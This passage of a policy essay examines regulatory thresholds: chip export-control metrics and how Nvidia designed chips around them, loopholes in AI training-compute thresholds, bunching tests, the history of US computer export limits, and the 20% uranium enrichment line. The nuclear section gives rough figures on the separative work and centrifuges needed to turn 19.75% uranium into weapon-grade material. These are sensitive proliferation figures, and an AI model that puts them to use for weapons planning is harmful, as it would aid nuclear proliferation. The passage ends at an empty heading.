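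A chip falls under the strictest controls if its performance is at least 4,800, or if its performance is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its performance is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Dividing that by its area of 826 mm² gives a density of about 6.0.

The density test is meant to stop customers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Suppose a manufacturer cuts the A100's design in half. Each half has a performance of only 2,496, but its density is still 6.0, so it needs a licence. A quarter of the design has a performance of 1,248 and does not need one, but the customer then has to buy four times as many chips and connect them all.

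A second, lower tier covers less powerful chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, it applies to chips with a performance of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its published specifications give a performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the first performance limit and the second density limit.

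| Chip | Processing performance | Density | Connection speed | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | Needed | Needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | Not needed | Needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | Not needed | Not needed |

The change of metric had some effect, since the H20 does less than half as much arithmetic as the A800. But once officials stopped measuring connection speed, Nvidia more than doubled it. The H20 also has faster memory than the H100, Nvidia's most powerful chip when the 2023 rule came out. Neither version of the rule measured memory speed, which matters most when a model is answering users.

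In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales anyway, then allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December it announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell much stronger chips to China for a 25% fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra.

Under the rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) will consider licences for China case by case if a chip's performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. It named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By AMD's specifications, the MI325X has a performance of about 20,900. Officials seem to have set the threshold to suit an existing chip, whereas in 2022 Nvidia had adapted a chip to meet the threshold.

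In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that very few of these chips had been shipped to China, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. The threshold was not the obstacle, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

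Chinese companies could also avoid the chip thresholds by renting time in other countries on chips they could not import, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a rule against this. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that chip sellers and data centres must now investigate who owns or controls their customers. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences, because the Commerce Secretary thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass chips on. Companies have 90 days to obtain the licences for sales already under way.

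### Capability from operations that nobody counts

AI developers have similar options. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways a developer could get a more capable model without a matching rise in its counted training compute, and proposes a change to the counting rules for each.

| What the developer does | Estimated effect | Proposed counting rule |
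|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes an existing model at length | New general capabilities once fine-tuning exceeds about 15% of the original compute | Count fine-tuning above 15%, whether in one session or several |
| Reuses an older model to train a new one | Up to about 10 times less compute | Regulate the new model if the old one was above the threshold, or divide the threshold by 10 |
| Expands a trained model with new parameters | 20–76% less compute | Halve the threshold, or cut it to a fifth to be cautious |
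| Spends more computation on each answer | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more per answer | Convert the extra computation into training compute and add it |

Some of these gaps have narrowed since December 2024, the date of the paper's data. California and Europe now count fine-tuning, and Europe also counts reused weights. Europe still leaves out the training of a teacher model, and neither counts the computation used to generate answers.

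The 15% figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Pistillo and Villalobos took a 2% fall in loss as the smallest that researchers could reliably tell from noise. A developer needs

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute to achieve it, or 14.4% more. They rounded this up to 15%.

This calculation is weak because it treats fine-tuning as a continuation of the original training. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that one method greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with only 0.1–1% of the original compute. A 15% allowance would also create a new threshold. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tune it with another 1.2 × 10^25, or 13% of the original compute. The total would be 1.02 × 10^26, but the official count would stay at 9 × 10^25.

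Dividing the threshold by ten for reused models would instead catch many models that had saved much less than that. Ten is the top of the range of savings, and in one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best models trained this way saved 60%, a factor of 2.5.

Whether a developer gains by shifting computation from training to answering depends on how many people use the model. Consider a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10^14 for each token of its answers, a thousand times the usual amount for its size. By Pistillo and Villalobos's estimates, it would perform about as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations that uses 10^12 per token. The developer saves 9.9 × 10^25 operations in training but uses 9.9 × 10^13 more for every token. The extra operations cancel the saving after a trillion tokens, which a popular chatbot could produce in a day. The approach is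 therefore much better suited to somebody who wants a few excellent answers, such as a company that uses a model only for its own research, than to a mass-market product.

A developer could also withhold the large model. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note for the law firm Fenwick, Harned describes a company that trains a teacher model with more than 10^25 operations, never offers it in Europe, and sells only a smaller student model there. He doubts that this would work, because the AI Act also lets officials classify a model by its capabilities. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a teacher an "incognito" model. They think much depends on whether regulators look for models that companies use only internally.

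### Telling evasion from efficiency

Pistillo and Villalobos call these routes potential loopholes and name no developer that has deliberately used one to escape a threshold. There seems to be no public case elsewhere either. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of good behaviour, since outsiders can rarely check how much compute a company uses.

All four techniques also have ordinary commercial uses. A company trains a small model from a large one because the small one is cheaper to run, and it reuses old weights to save the cost of training from scratch. Developers were doing both before any law had a compute threshold, and the practices are too common to treat every case as evasion.

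A better test is whether the party would have made the same choice without the rule. Nvidia would have had no reason to slow down the A800's connections, since a slower chip is worth less to every customer, so the change was an adaptation to the rule, although it was lawful and Nvidia made it openly. A related test is whether the choice changed once the rule no longer applied, and the range of the BrahMos missile did rise after the restriction ended. For the Mogami class, the evidence is in the design, which allowed for guns that the treaty did not permit.

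The Claude models of 2026 that fell below California's threshold seem more likely to have done so through efficiency than through an effort to avoid the law. Anthropic credits better algorithms, which would have lowered its costs regardless of the law. Anthropic has also asked for a threshold of 10^25. A company that had arranged its training to stay under 10^26 would be unlikely to do that, although it might if it expected the lower threshold to hurt its competitors more.

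A regulator who only wants to know how many dangerous models the threshold misses can ignore a company's motive for staying below it. The motive matters for penalties and for predicting what the company will do next. Lowering the threshold will bring the company's models back under the rules if it became more efficient for its own reasons, but a company that was avoiding the rules may well adapt again.

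### What bunching can reveal

Researchers can test whether a threshold changes behaviour without knowing companies' intentions, by looking at how cases are distributed around it. If parties adapt, unusually many cases should fall just on the favourable side of the number and unusually few on the other. Economists call this bunching.

*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, a 2018 paper by the economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee, studies Japan's fuel-economy targets for cars, which depended on a car's weight and changed in steps. Under the older schedule, a car of 1,265 kg had a target of 16 kilometres per litre, while one of 1,266 kg had a target of 13. A manufacturer whose car was just under a step could get a much easier target by making the car slightly heavier.

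Ito and Sallee counted the new cars on the Japanese market at each weight from 2001 to 2013. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts away from the steps to estimate how many cars there would have been near each step without the rule, and measured bunching as the excess over that curve. They estimated that the rule led manufacturers to make about 10% of cars heavier, by an average of 110 kg. When the government later moved the steps, the bunches moved with them, so the bunching is unlikely to be a coincidence.

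The method's result depends on the smooth curve, which nobody can observe. It gives the share of cars that manufacturers changed but not which ones, since some cars would have weighed 1,270 kg anyway. It also finds only changes in the measured quantity. If a manufacturer had escaped the rule by selling a vehicle that didn't legally count as a car, the weights would not have shown it.

The main obstacle to testing for bunching in AI is the small number of models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024 and none above 10^26. A bunching test needs models close to the threshold, for example within a factor of two on either side. If each of these models were equally likely to fall above or below the threshold without adaptation, five models would all fall below it by chance about 3% of the time. With only five models, all five would therefore have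 to be below the threshold before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 20, at least 15 would have to be below it.

Even 20 models would be a small sample. Suppose that 30% of the companies that would have finished just above the threshold cut their training to finish just below it. About 65% of the models would then be below the threshold. With 20 models, the test would detect this large effect only about a quarter of the time. Researchers would need nearly 70 models to detect it 80% of the time.

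The test would be even harder in practice. Developers train more small models than large ones, so even honest companies would produce somewhat more models just below the threshold than just above it. Outside estimates of compute can be wrong by a factor of two or more, which would spread any cluster of models near the threshold across the whole range. European companies have to notify the Commission about models above 10^25 but not about models below it, so official records will lack the models below the threshold that the comparison needs.

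The best place to look for bunching is the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models. Pistillo and Villalobos found hundreds of models above that level. Researchers could compare models released before and after the Commission published the number, as Ito and Sallee did when the steps moved. But the duties that begin at 10^23 are fairly light, so a lack of bunching there would be weak evidence that there is none at 10^25.

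### Defences and what they cost

One defence is to regulate what a party is trying to do as well as what it has built. The Washington treaty banned governments from preparing merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except for strengthening their decks to hold guns of up to 6 inches. It also banned members from building oversized warships for countries outside the treaty, and from giving or selling their own warships to foreign navies. Under the London treaty, a new ship built to do the work of certain exempt vessels would normally count against a country's warship tonnage.

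Diplomats also tried to limit rearming. The next London treaty, of 1936, barred ships whose guns already exceeded the new limits from receiving larger ones, according to the text at the National Library of New Zealand. Japan did not sign, so the rule did not bind it, and the Mogamis got their new guns three years later.

BIS has similar provisions for chips. Since 2023, a company has needed a licence to take delivery of restricted chips anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Chip factories must also watch for signs that a customer is hiding a restricted design.

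These clauses make the rules less certain, which also hurts honest companies. In comments on the 2022 rule, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), one company or group warned that only a few specialists could understand it, and that others might break it unknowingly or refuse legitimate sales to be safe. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the calculations. Nvidia could design the A800 with confidence because the 2022 test was so clear. Officials who want to prevent this kind of redesign have to give up some of that clarity, and some lawful trade will be lost as a result.

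An AI law could let a regulator count two training runs as one if the developer separated them mainly to stay below the threshold. The regulator would have to prove that purpose, which usually means finding internal emails, because the developer could almost always offer a plausible engineering reason for the separation.

Another defence is to spread the duties over several thresholds. When all the duties begin at 10^25 operations, a company that planned to use 1.1 × 10^25 can avoid every one of them by training slightly less. If the duties cost $5 million a year, the company gains by stopping early whenever the last tenth of the training is worth less than that. If a simple notification costing $50,000 began at 3 × 10^24 instead, an outside test at 10^25 and the remaining duties at 3 × 10^25, stopping just below any one threshold would save the company less, because it would avoid only some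 of the duties it would otherwise face.

BIS applied graduated duties to chips just below its strictest threshold. An exporter must notify the government, which then has 25 days to decide whether the sale needs a licence. The H20 shows the limits of this approach, because Nvidia placed the chip just below the lower tier instead, though it had to give up half the A800's processing performance to do so. Graduated duties also create paperwork for more companies and more definitions for lawyers to dispute. A notification tier for AI would also give regulators the figures from just below the threshold that they need to test for bunching.

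Regulators can also add up related activities, so that parties can't avoid a threshold by splitting one large activity into several small ones. The London treaty capped each country's total tonnage in a category as well as the size of each ship. Pistillo and Villalobos would add together repeated rounds of fine-tuning. It is hard to decide which activities to count together. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers combined six openly available language models and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a standard test. A regulator could add up the training compute of all six, but then anyone who connected enough small models would exceed the threshold, whether or not the combination was dangerous. Limits on totals also give parties a new reason to misreport, since Japan could use any tonnage it left out of a Mogami's declared weight for another cruiser.

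Finally, regulators could check some cases below the threshold at random. At the end of 2024, fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 operations and fewer than 20 had trained one above 10^25, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Suppose that 20 companies have their largest model between those two levels, and each year a regulator examines five chosen at random from all 20. A company that had quietly built a dangerous model would have a 25% chance of being examined in any one year and a 58% chance of being examined at least once in three years.

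Of these defences, only random checks would also measure how often the threshold misses dangerous models. A random sample would be unbiased, unlike the incidents that companies chose to disclose in 2026, but five checks are very few. If the regulator found nothing dangerous in the first year, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most eight of the 20 companies had a dangerous model.

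The examinations would burden companies that lawmakers meant to leave alone. A small developer would have to keep records and prepare for an examination that might never happen, and California would need new legal powers to carry one out. The regulator could get a firm answer by examining all 20 companies, but that would affect them in much the same way as lowering the threshold to 10^24.

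## Keeping the threshold up to date

A fixed threshold goes out of date even if nobody tries to avoid it. As hardware gets cheaper, ordinary products and smaller companies cross a threshold that once covered only exceptional ones, which is a reason to raise it. As methods improve, people can reach a dangerous capability with less of whatever officials count, which is a reason to lower it. A regulator therefore can't tell from a threshold's age alone which way to move it.

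### Computers that outgrew their export limit

Cheaper hardware became a problem for the US government in the 1990s, when it controlled exports of whole computers by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, records how the licensing threshold rose for countries such as China and Russia.

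| Year of the decision | Speed above which an exporter needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers, then 28,000 for everyone |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

By 2004 a new desktop computer could do 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that had needed a licence in 1992. Without the increases in the threshold, the Commerce Department would have required licences for ordinary office computers.

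From late 1997, the President had to justify each increase in the threshold to Congress, and part of the increase could take effect only after six months. On February 1, 2000, the day the wait for one increase ended, the Clinton administration announced the next. That one took full effect on August 14, and the administration announced another on August 30. Congress then cut the waiting period to 60 days.

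In *Export Controls* (2002), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise in the threshold, or roughly one doubling a year. The law required the President's justifications to cover three subjects: whether other countries sold such computers, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that the latest justification dealt almost entirely with the first, and did so badly.

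Availability is a weak argument on its own, because a computer doesn't become less useful to a weapons designer when more people own one. McLoughlin and Fergusson mention that engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a 958-MTOPS supercomputer. A country that bought a computer of that speed in 2002 could do the same calculations. It would still have needed aircraft designers, and secret data from real tests to simulate nuclear explosions, but it would have needed those in 1992 too.

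Officials may raise a threshold because the cases just above it are harmless, or because they are dangerous but nobody can control them any longer. The second reason can be good, but officials who act on it should say that they are giving up control and consider what to do instead.

The claim that nobody could control the computers was disputed. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford study behind the 1996 increase lacked evidence for this claim. (After that increase, the number of licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.) The evidence was stronger by the time of GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), because engineers had linked ordinary, unlicensed computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. Staff at Los Alamos said that people in China and India knew how to build such clusters, though running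 one was harder than building it.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS is the clearest example of the risk in relying on industry for the facts behind a threshold. It began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Industry representatives told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002. The President's report named ten companies that would make them. When GAO asked the ten, only Unisys was making them, and several had no plans to because they saw no market for such a powerful machine. Commerce had not formally studied foreign availability because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally.

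The Commerce Department rejected these findings, and the State Department argued that clusters had made the controls pointless anyway. The government's position gained some support in December 2002, when the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, revised their own list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) put the resulting control level at 190,000 MTOPS. GAO had shown a failure of procedure, since the administration accepted a sales forecast without checking it, but not that the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS could have lasted much longer.

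### Changing the unit

Raising the threshold eventually stopped helping because MTOPS had become a poor measure of what officials cared about. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the old formula included operations on short numbers, which cheap chips could by then do quickly for video and sound. This could overstate a computer's value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The formula also treated a collection of ordinary processors much like a vector supercomputer, a specialised machine that applies one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more for national security.

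The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on long, 64-bit numbers and multiplies the speed by a weight:

adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second.

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, and the threshold was 0.75. A machine with vector processors therefore reached the threshold at about 0.83 trillion operations a second, and a machine without them at 2.5 trillion. Officials had considered adding memory speed or the speed of connections between processors, but found that these formulas were hard to define or needed more confidential data from manufacturers.

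Officials also had to convert several smaller thresholds elsewhere in the regulations. One, for countries on the US terrorism list, was 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 chip from the 1980s. They calculated the 386's performance under the new formula, rounded up, and wrote 0.00001 into the rule. Another, at 500 MTOPS, determined how the government processed licence applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that this threshold had been "repeatedly overlooked" while the main one rose.

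Although the new threshold used a better unit, the Wassenaar countries agreed in December 2009 to raise it as well, and the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its rules to match.

AI regulators may face the same choice between changing the number and changing the unit it is measured in. *Beyond Training* points out that even the most detailed framework for updating Europe's threshold covers only training, and leaves enforcement for the computation used to run models as an open problem. If capability keeps coming to depend more on that computation, raising or lowering the training threshold will not account for the shift.

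### How many models will cross the AI thresholds

The first known model above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It assumed that the largest training run's compute would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. The 2030 projection fell to 61 with slower investment and fewer leading developers, and rose to 528 with an investment boom.

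Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They modelled how each year's releases would be distributed by compute, then counted those above the threshold.

The best public count is still well below that. Epoch AI lists 33 models that probably exceed 10^25 and another 22 that it cannot rule out. The newest date from mid-2025, so today's total must be higher. About a dozen of the 33 appeared in the first half of 2025. At that pace, about 24 a year, there would be about 117 by the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range but near the bottom.

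A growing number of models doesn't necessarily mean that the law covers many more companies. The 33 models came from only 12 organisations, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. If the total reaches 300 mainly because the same companies release more models, the Commission will have more to read, but the law will not have spread to small firms. It will spread to them if cheaper chips bring in new developers. The forecasts count only models, so they can't show which of these will happen.

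The counts are also getting harder to trust, partly because training methods are improving. When a company doesn't disclose a model's compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's test scores. For models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A developer that trains more efficiently gets a high score from less compute, so this method will overestimate how much it used. Epoch recognised the problem and declined to make such estimates for several newer models. The target date for the forecast of 30 models above 10^26 is only weeks away, but Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below that level, which gives outsiders good reason to doubt any count based on capability.

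### The same capability for less compute

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If it falls by a factor of *a* each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now will take

10^26 / *a*^*t*

after *t* years. The table applies this to the lowest and highest estimates and to a value in between.

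| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 25 months |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | About 7 months |

On the lowest estimate, if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, matching a model trained at California's threshold would take an amount of compute close to Europe's threshold after two years, and would fall below it soon after. On the highest estimate, 60-fold a year, it would by then take less than the 10^23 operations at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. We can't be confident that a 60-fold annual improvement would continue for two years, but even the 3-fold rate would quickly make a threshold written into a statute out of date.

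The arithmetic also assumes that a fixed capability stays equally dangerous, but the danger depends on what other people do. If a model can find a certain kind of software flaw, and programmers use similar models to fix those flaws first, a later model with the same skill is less of a threat. Defences against biological weapons improve much more slowly, so the assumption is more reliable there.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. In his paper, he considers how a compute ceiling on training could fail under a treaty that also required large groups of chips to be in monitored data centres. Such a ceiling works only if dangerous models need more compute than the treaty allows and nobody can gather that much compute outside the monitored sites.

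Training spread over many small sites would undermine the second condition. Suppose a site with 1,000 chips is too small to need monitoring, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The site can perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. Ten such sites working on one model could together perform about 3.5 × 10^25 if slow connections between them didn't reduce their output. In practice they would, by an amount that depends on technical progress that Barnett would like governments to restrict.

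The laws in California and Europe count a model's total training operations wherever they take place, so spreading training across several sites would not change the figure an honest company reports. It would make the total harder for outsiders to detect, because a dishonest company would no longer need a single huge building that inspectors could find.

Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the cluster size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic. Each would bring more legitimate users under supervision, and he concedes that a capable adversary might disguise the traffic. If a single consumer graphics chip could ever train a dangerous model, he thinks compute-based rules would probably become unworkable.

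He also proposes slowing the drift by having governments restrict research that makes training more efficient. Governments might also track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This would keep a threshold meaningful for longer, but it is far more intrusive than revising a number. It would also fail against AI systems that could do the research themselves.

### Raise it or lower it

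Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^25 operations today, the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. After two years, the legislature would need to raise the threshold to about 2.1 × 10^26 to cover only the leading models, or lower it to about 1.1 × 10^24 to cover every model that can do what a 10^25-operation model can do today. These two thresholds differ by a factor of 190.

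Much of the argument over 10^25 and 10^26 is therefore about purpose, and people who accept the same data can disagree about where the threshold should be. Those who want to regulate the frontier will ask for a higher threshold as the number of models grows, while those worried about a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon, will want a lower one because of efficiency gains.

The EU AI Act focuses mostly on the frontier, because its standard of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones. California's law is less consistent. Its definition of catastrophic risk is absolute, since the threshold of 50 casualties doesn't depend on what the best model can do. But the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep the definition of a frontier model focused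 on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If a two-year-old capability were enough to cause a catastrophe, the department could follow these instructions exactly and still recommend a threshold that excluded models with that capability.

### Reactor fuel just below 20%

The IAEA's 20% line for uranium is an unusual case of drift, because the nuclear industry wants to keep more uranium just below the line even though the physics has not changed. Ordinary power stations use fuel with less than 5% uranium-235. Many designers of new, smaller reactors want high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), often enriched to 19.75%. Research reactors have used such fuel for decades, usually in kilogram quantities, but a power reactor may need tonnes.

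The IAEA's rules change abruptly at 20% enrichment. Suppose a reactor holds 5 tonnes of uranium. At 19.75% enrichment, it contains about 988 kg of uranium-235, or 13 significant quantities (SQs), and under the 2001 goals inspectors would aim to detect a diversion from fresh fuel within a year. At 20%, it contains 1,000 kg, but this comes to 40 SQs because the SQ is a third as large, and the detection goal is one month.

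In a June 2024 article in *Science*, R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Edwin Lyman, Richard Garwin (who had wanted a lower SQ for plutonium in 1994) and two colleagues challenged the line. They argued that a country or group could make a bomb from 19.75% uranium without enriching it further, and that about a tonne could be enough for an explosion like the one at Hiroshima. They asked for a new official review and suggested that limiting power-reactor fuel to 10–12% enrichment would be a reasonable balance of risks and benefits.

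There are practical arguments for keeping the threshold at 20%. A bomb containing a tonne of uranium would be too heavy for most missiles, and a government that had the fuel would probably rather enrich it further. Since the late 1970s the United States has also persuaded many countries to convert research reactors from weapon-grade uranium to fuel just under 20%. It would be awkward to tell those countries that the safe replacement had become suspect. Some of the new reactors also might not work as designed with 10% fuel.

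Enriching the fuel further would take relatively little work, so the need for this step offers limited reassurance. By the standard formula, a state needs about 140 kg of 19.75% uranium and 276 separative work units to produce 25 kg of weapon-grade material, if it leaves 4% uranium-235 in the waste. That is about a twentieth of the work needed to start from natural uranium. A hidden plant with 200 centrifuges, each providing 5 units a year, could finish in about 100 days, well within the one-year detection goal. Yet the 140 kg of fuel contains only 28 kg of uranium-235, little more than a third of the IAEA's 75 kg SQ. That figure fits natural uranium better, because enriching natural uranium leaves much more of the uranium-235 in the waste.

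This criticism does not depend on whether a bomb made directly from HALEU would work, which outsiders can't easily settle because the relevant calculations are secret. It suggests that the IAEA could make a smaller change than moving the line, by creating a middle band from 10% to 20% with a lower SQ and a shorter detection time. The agency's recommendations on protecting material from theft already treat uranium in that band separately from less enriched uranium. A middle band would require more inspections but would not make existing fuel illegal.

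### Who may change the number

The IAEA has generally kept its published values and changed how it applies them. The SQs have stayed the same for decades, mainly because of cost and politics, while the Agency has replaced uniform time limits with targets for each state. This lets it adapt without asking every member government to agree on a new number. But outsiders now find it harder to tell what standard inspectors apply to a given country, because the Agency doesn't publish its plans for individual states.

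California left the decision to its legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lawmakers removed that power to address opponents' concerns. They replaced it with an annual report from the Department of Technology, whose recommendations the legislature is free to ignore. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider the views of academics, companies and open-source developers, and align with any federal definition to the extent that doing so fits the law's purposes.

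One reason to remove the power was that the Attorney General also enforces the law, and an official who can both widen a law and collect penalties under it might be tempted to widen it. But every change now needs a new bill, and other governments have copied the number. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York, Illinois and a draft federal bill all use 10^26. New York's original text also covered distilled models and set a minimum compute cost of $100 million, but the state dropped both in March 2026 in favour of California's wording. Uniform definitions make compliance easier, but they also mean four legislatures may have to act to remove an outdated number.

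The European Commission can act faster because Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation it adopts itself. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, normally have three months to object. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Ansari notes that it provides no formula, so the Commission must decide each time whether to change the threshold and by how much.

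Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Commission's research centre, proposed regular reviews, with expert assessments of the threshold between reviews. Ansari reports that they also recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. Of the 25 models above 10^25 for which Epoch AI gives a figure, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would have stayed above the new threshold. But the advice came a year before Anthropic's disclosure, and by late 2026 a threshold of 10^26 would have removed the presumption from most of that year's Claude models. As of July 2026, the Commission had not taken the advice, and the Act's threshold was still 10^25.

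Delay matters more when methods improve quickly. The next table shows how far the compute needed for a given capability would fall between the recommendation of a new threshold and the date it takes effect. For California, the table assumes that the legislature passes an ordinary bill in one year and that the bill takes effect at the start of the next, about a year after the recommendation.

| Procedure | Typical wait | Fall at 3-fold a year | Fall at 60-fold a year |
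|---|---|---|---|
| US computer exports after 2000 | 60 days | 1.2-fold | 2-fold |
| European delegated act | 3 months | 1.3-fold | 2.8-fold |
| California statute | 1 year | 3-fold | 60-fold |

These waits begin only after someone has chosen the new number, and choosing it can easily take longer than the wait itself. At the lower rate, the European procedure is fast enough, and California's is tolerable if the legislature acts every year. At the higher rate, California's number would be out of date before it took effect.

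Quick changes to the threshold are hard on developers, who plan large training runs months ahead and may spend more than $100 million on one. A company that designed a run to use 8 × 10^25 operations would have a fair complaint if officials lowered the threshold to 10^25 halfway through. In California, lowering the threshold would also turn some models already on the market into frontier models, because the law defines a frontier model by the amount of compute used to train it. Lawmakers could keep the old threshold for the heavier duties on runs that had already begun, and apply the new one immediately for lighter duties such as incident reporting.

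A formula would update the threshold quickly and give developers notice. For example, a law could multiply the threshold by a fixed factor each January. But the legislature would have to guess the rate of change in advance, and if its guess is off by a factor of 1.5 a year, the threshold will be off by a factor of 7.6 after five years. Somebody must also first decide whether the threshold should rise with the frontier or fall as efficiency improves.

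Another kind of formula ties the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, whereas a fixed threshold would cover more new models each year. The relative threshold has an advantage for a law about frontier models, because the regulator's workload stays about the same.

Setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would also make a company's duties depend on its rivals. If the largest run used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 would be covered. If a competitor then trained a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and the smaller model would no longer be covered, although it would be no less dangerous. Calculating the threshold would also require knowing how much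 compute the largest run had used, which companies tend to keep secret.

A regulator could deal with part of this by collecting the figures confidentially and publishing one number each year, valid for the next twelve months. The Commission already receives the compute totals of models above its threshold, but California has no equivalent reporting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a transparency report that covers details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. The Department of Technology therefore has to advise on a compute threshold without a right to the most relevant data.

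The Commerce Department was in that situation when it relied on the computer industry in 2001. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal AI centre write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with the private sector. Consultation is hard to avoid, since the companies know most about their own models. But in the MTOPS case, officials treated a forecast from companies with a stake in the outcome as a finding, and all seven revisions raised the threshold.

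Companies that want to sell more will usually ask for a higher threshold, and they are better organised than the people who would benefit from a lower one. AI is less predictable, because Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold and its critics say this would hurt smaller rivals. Either side could capture an official. The 1997 law on computer exports sensibly guarded against this by making the President explain to Congress what people could do with the newly released machines. A related law required GAO to assess the proposed changes, but GAO did not publish its criticism of the move to 190,000 MTOPS until August 2002, about five months after the new threshold took effect.

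## Combining thresholds with judgment

Any threshold will miss some dangerous cases, however often officials revise it. Many regimes therefore keep the original duty in force alongside the threshold, so that someone can act on the cases it misses. This depends on human judgment, and the people who exercise it may be slow, biased or too few.

### Chemical weapons

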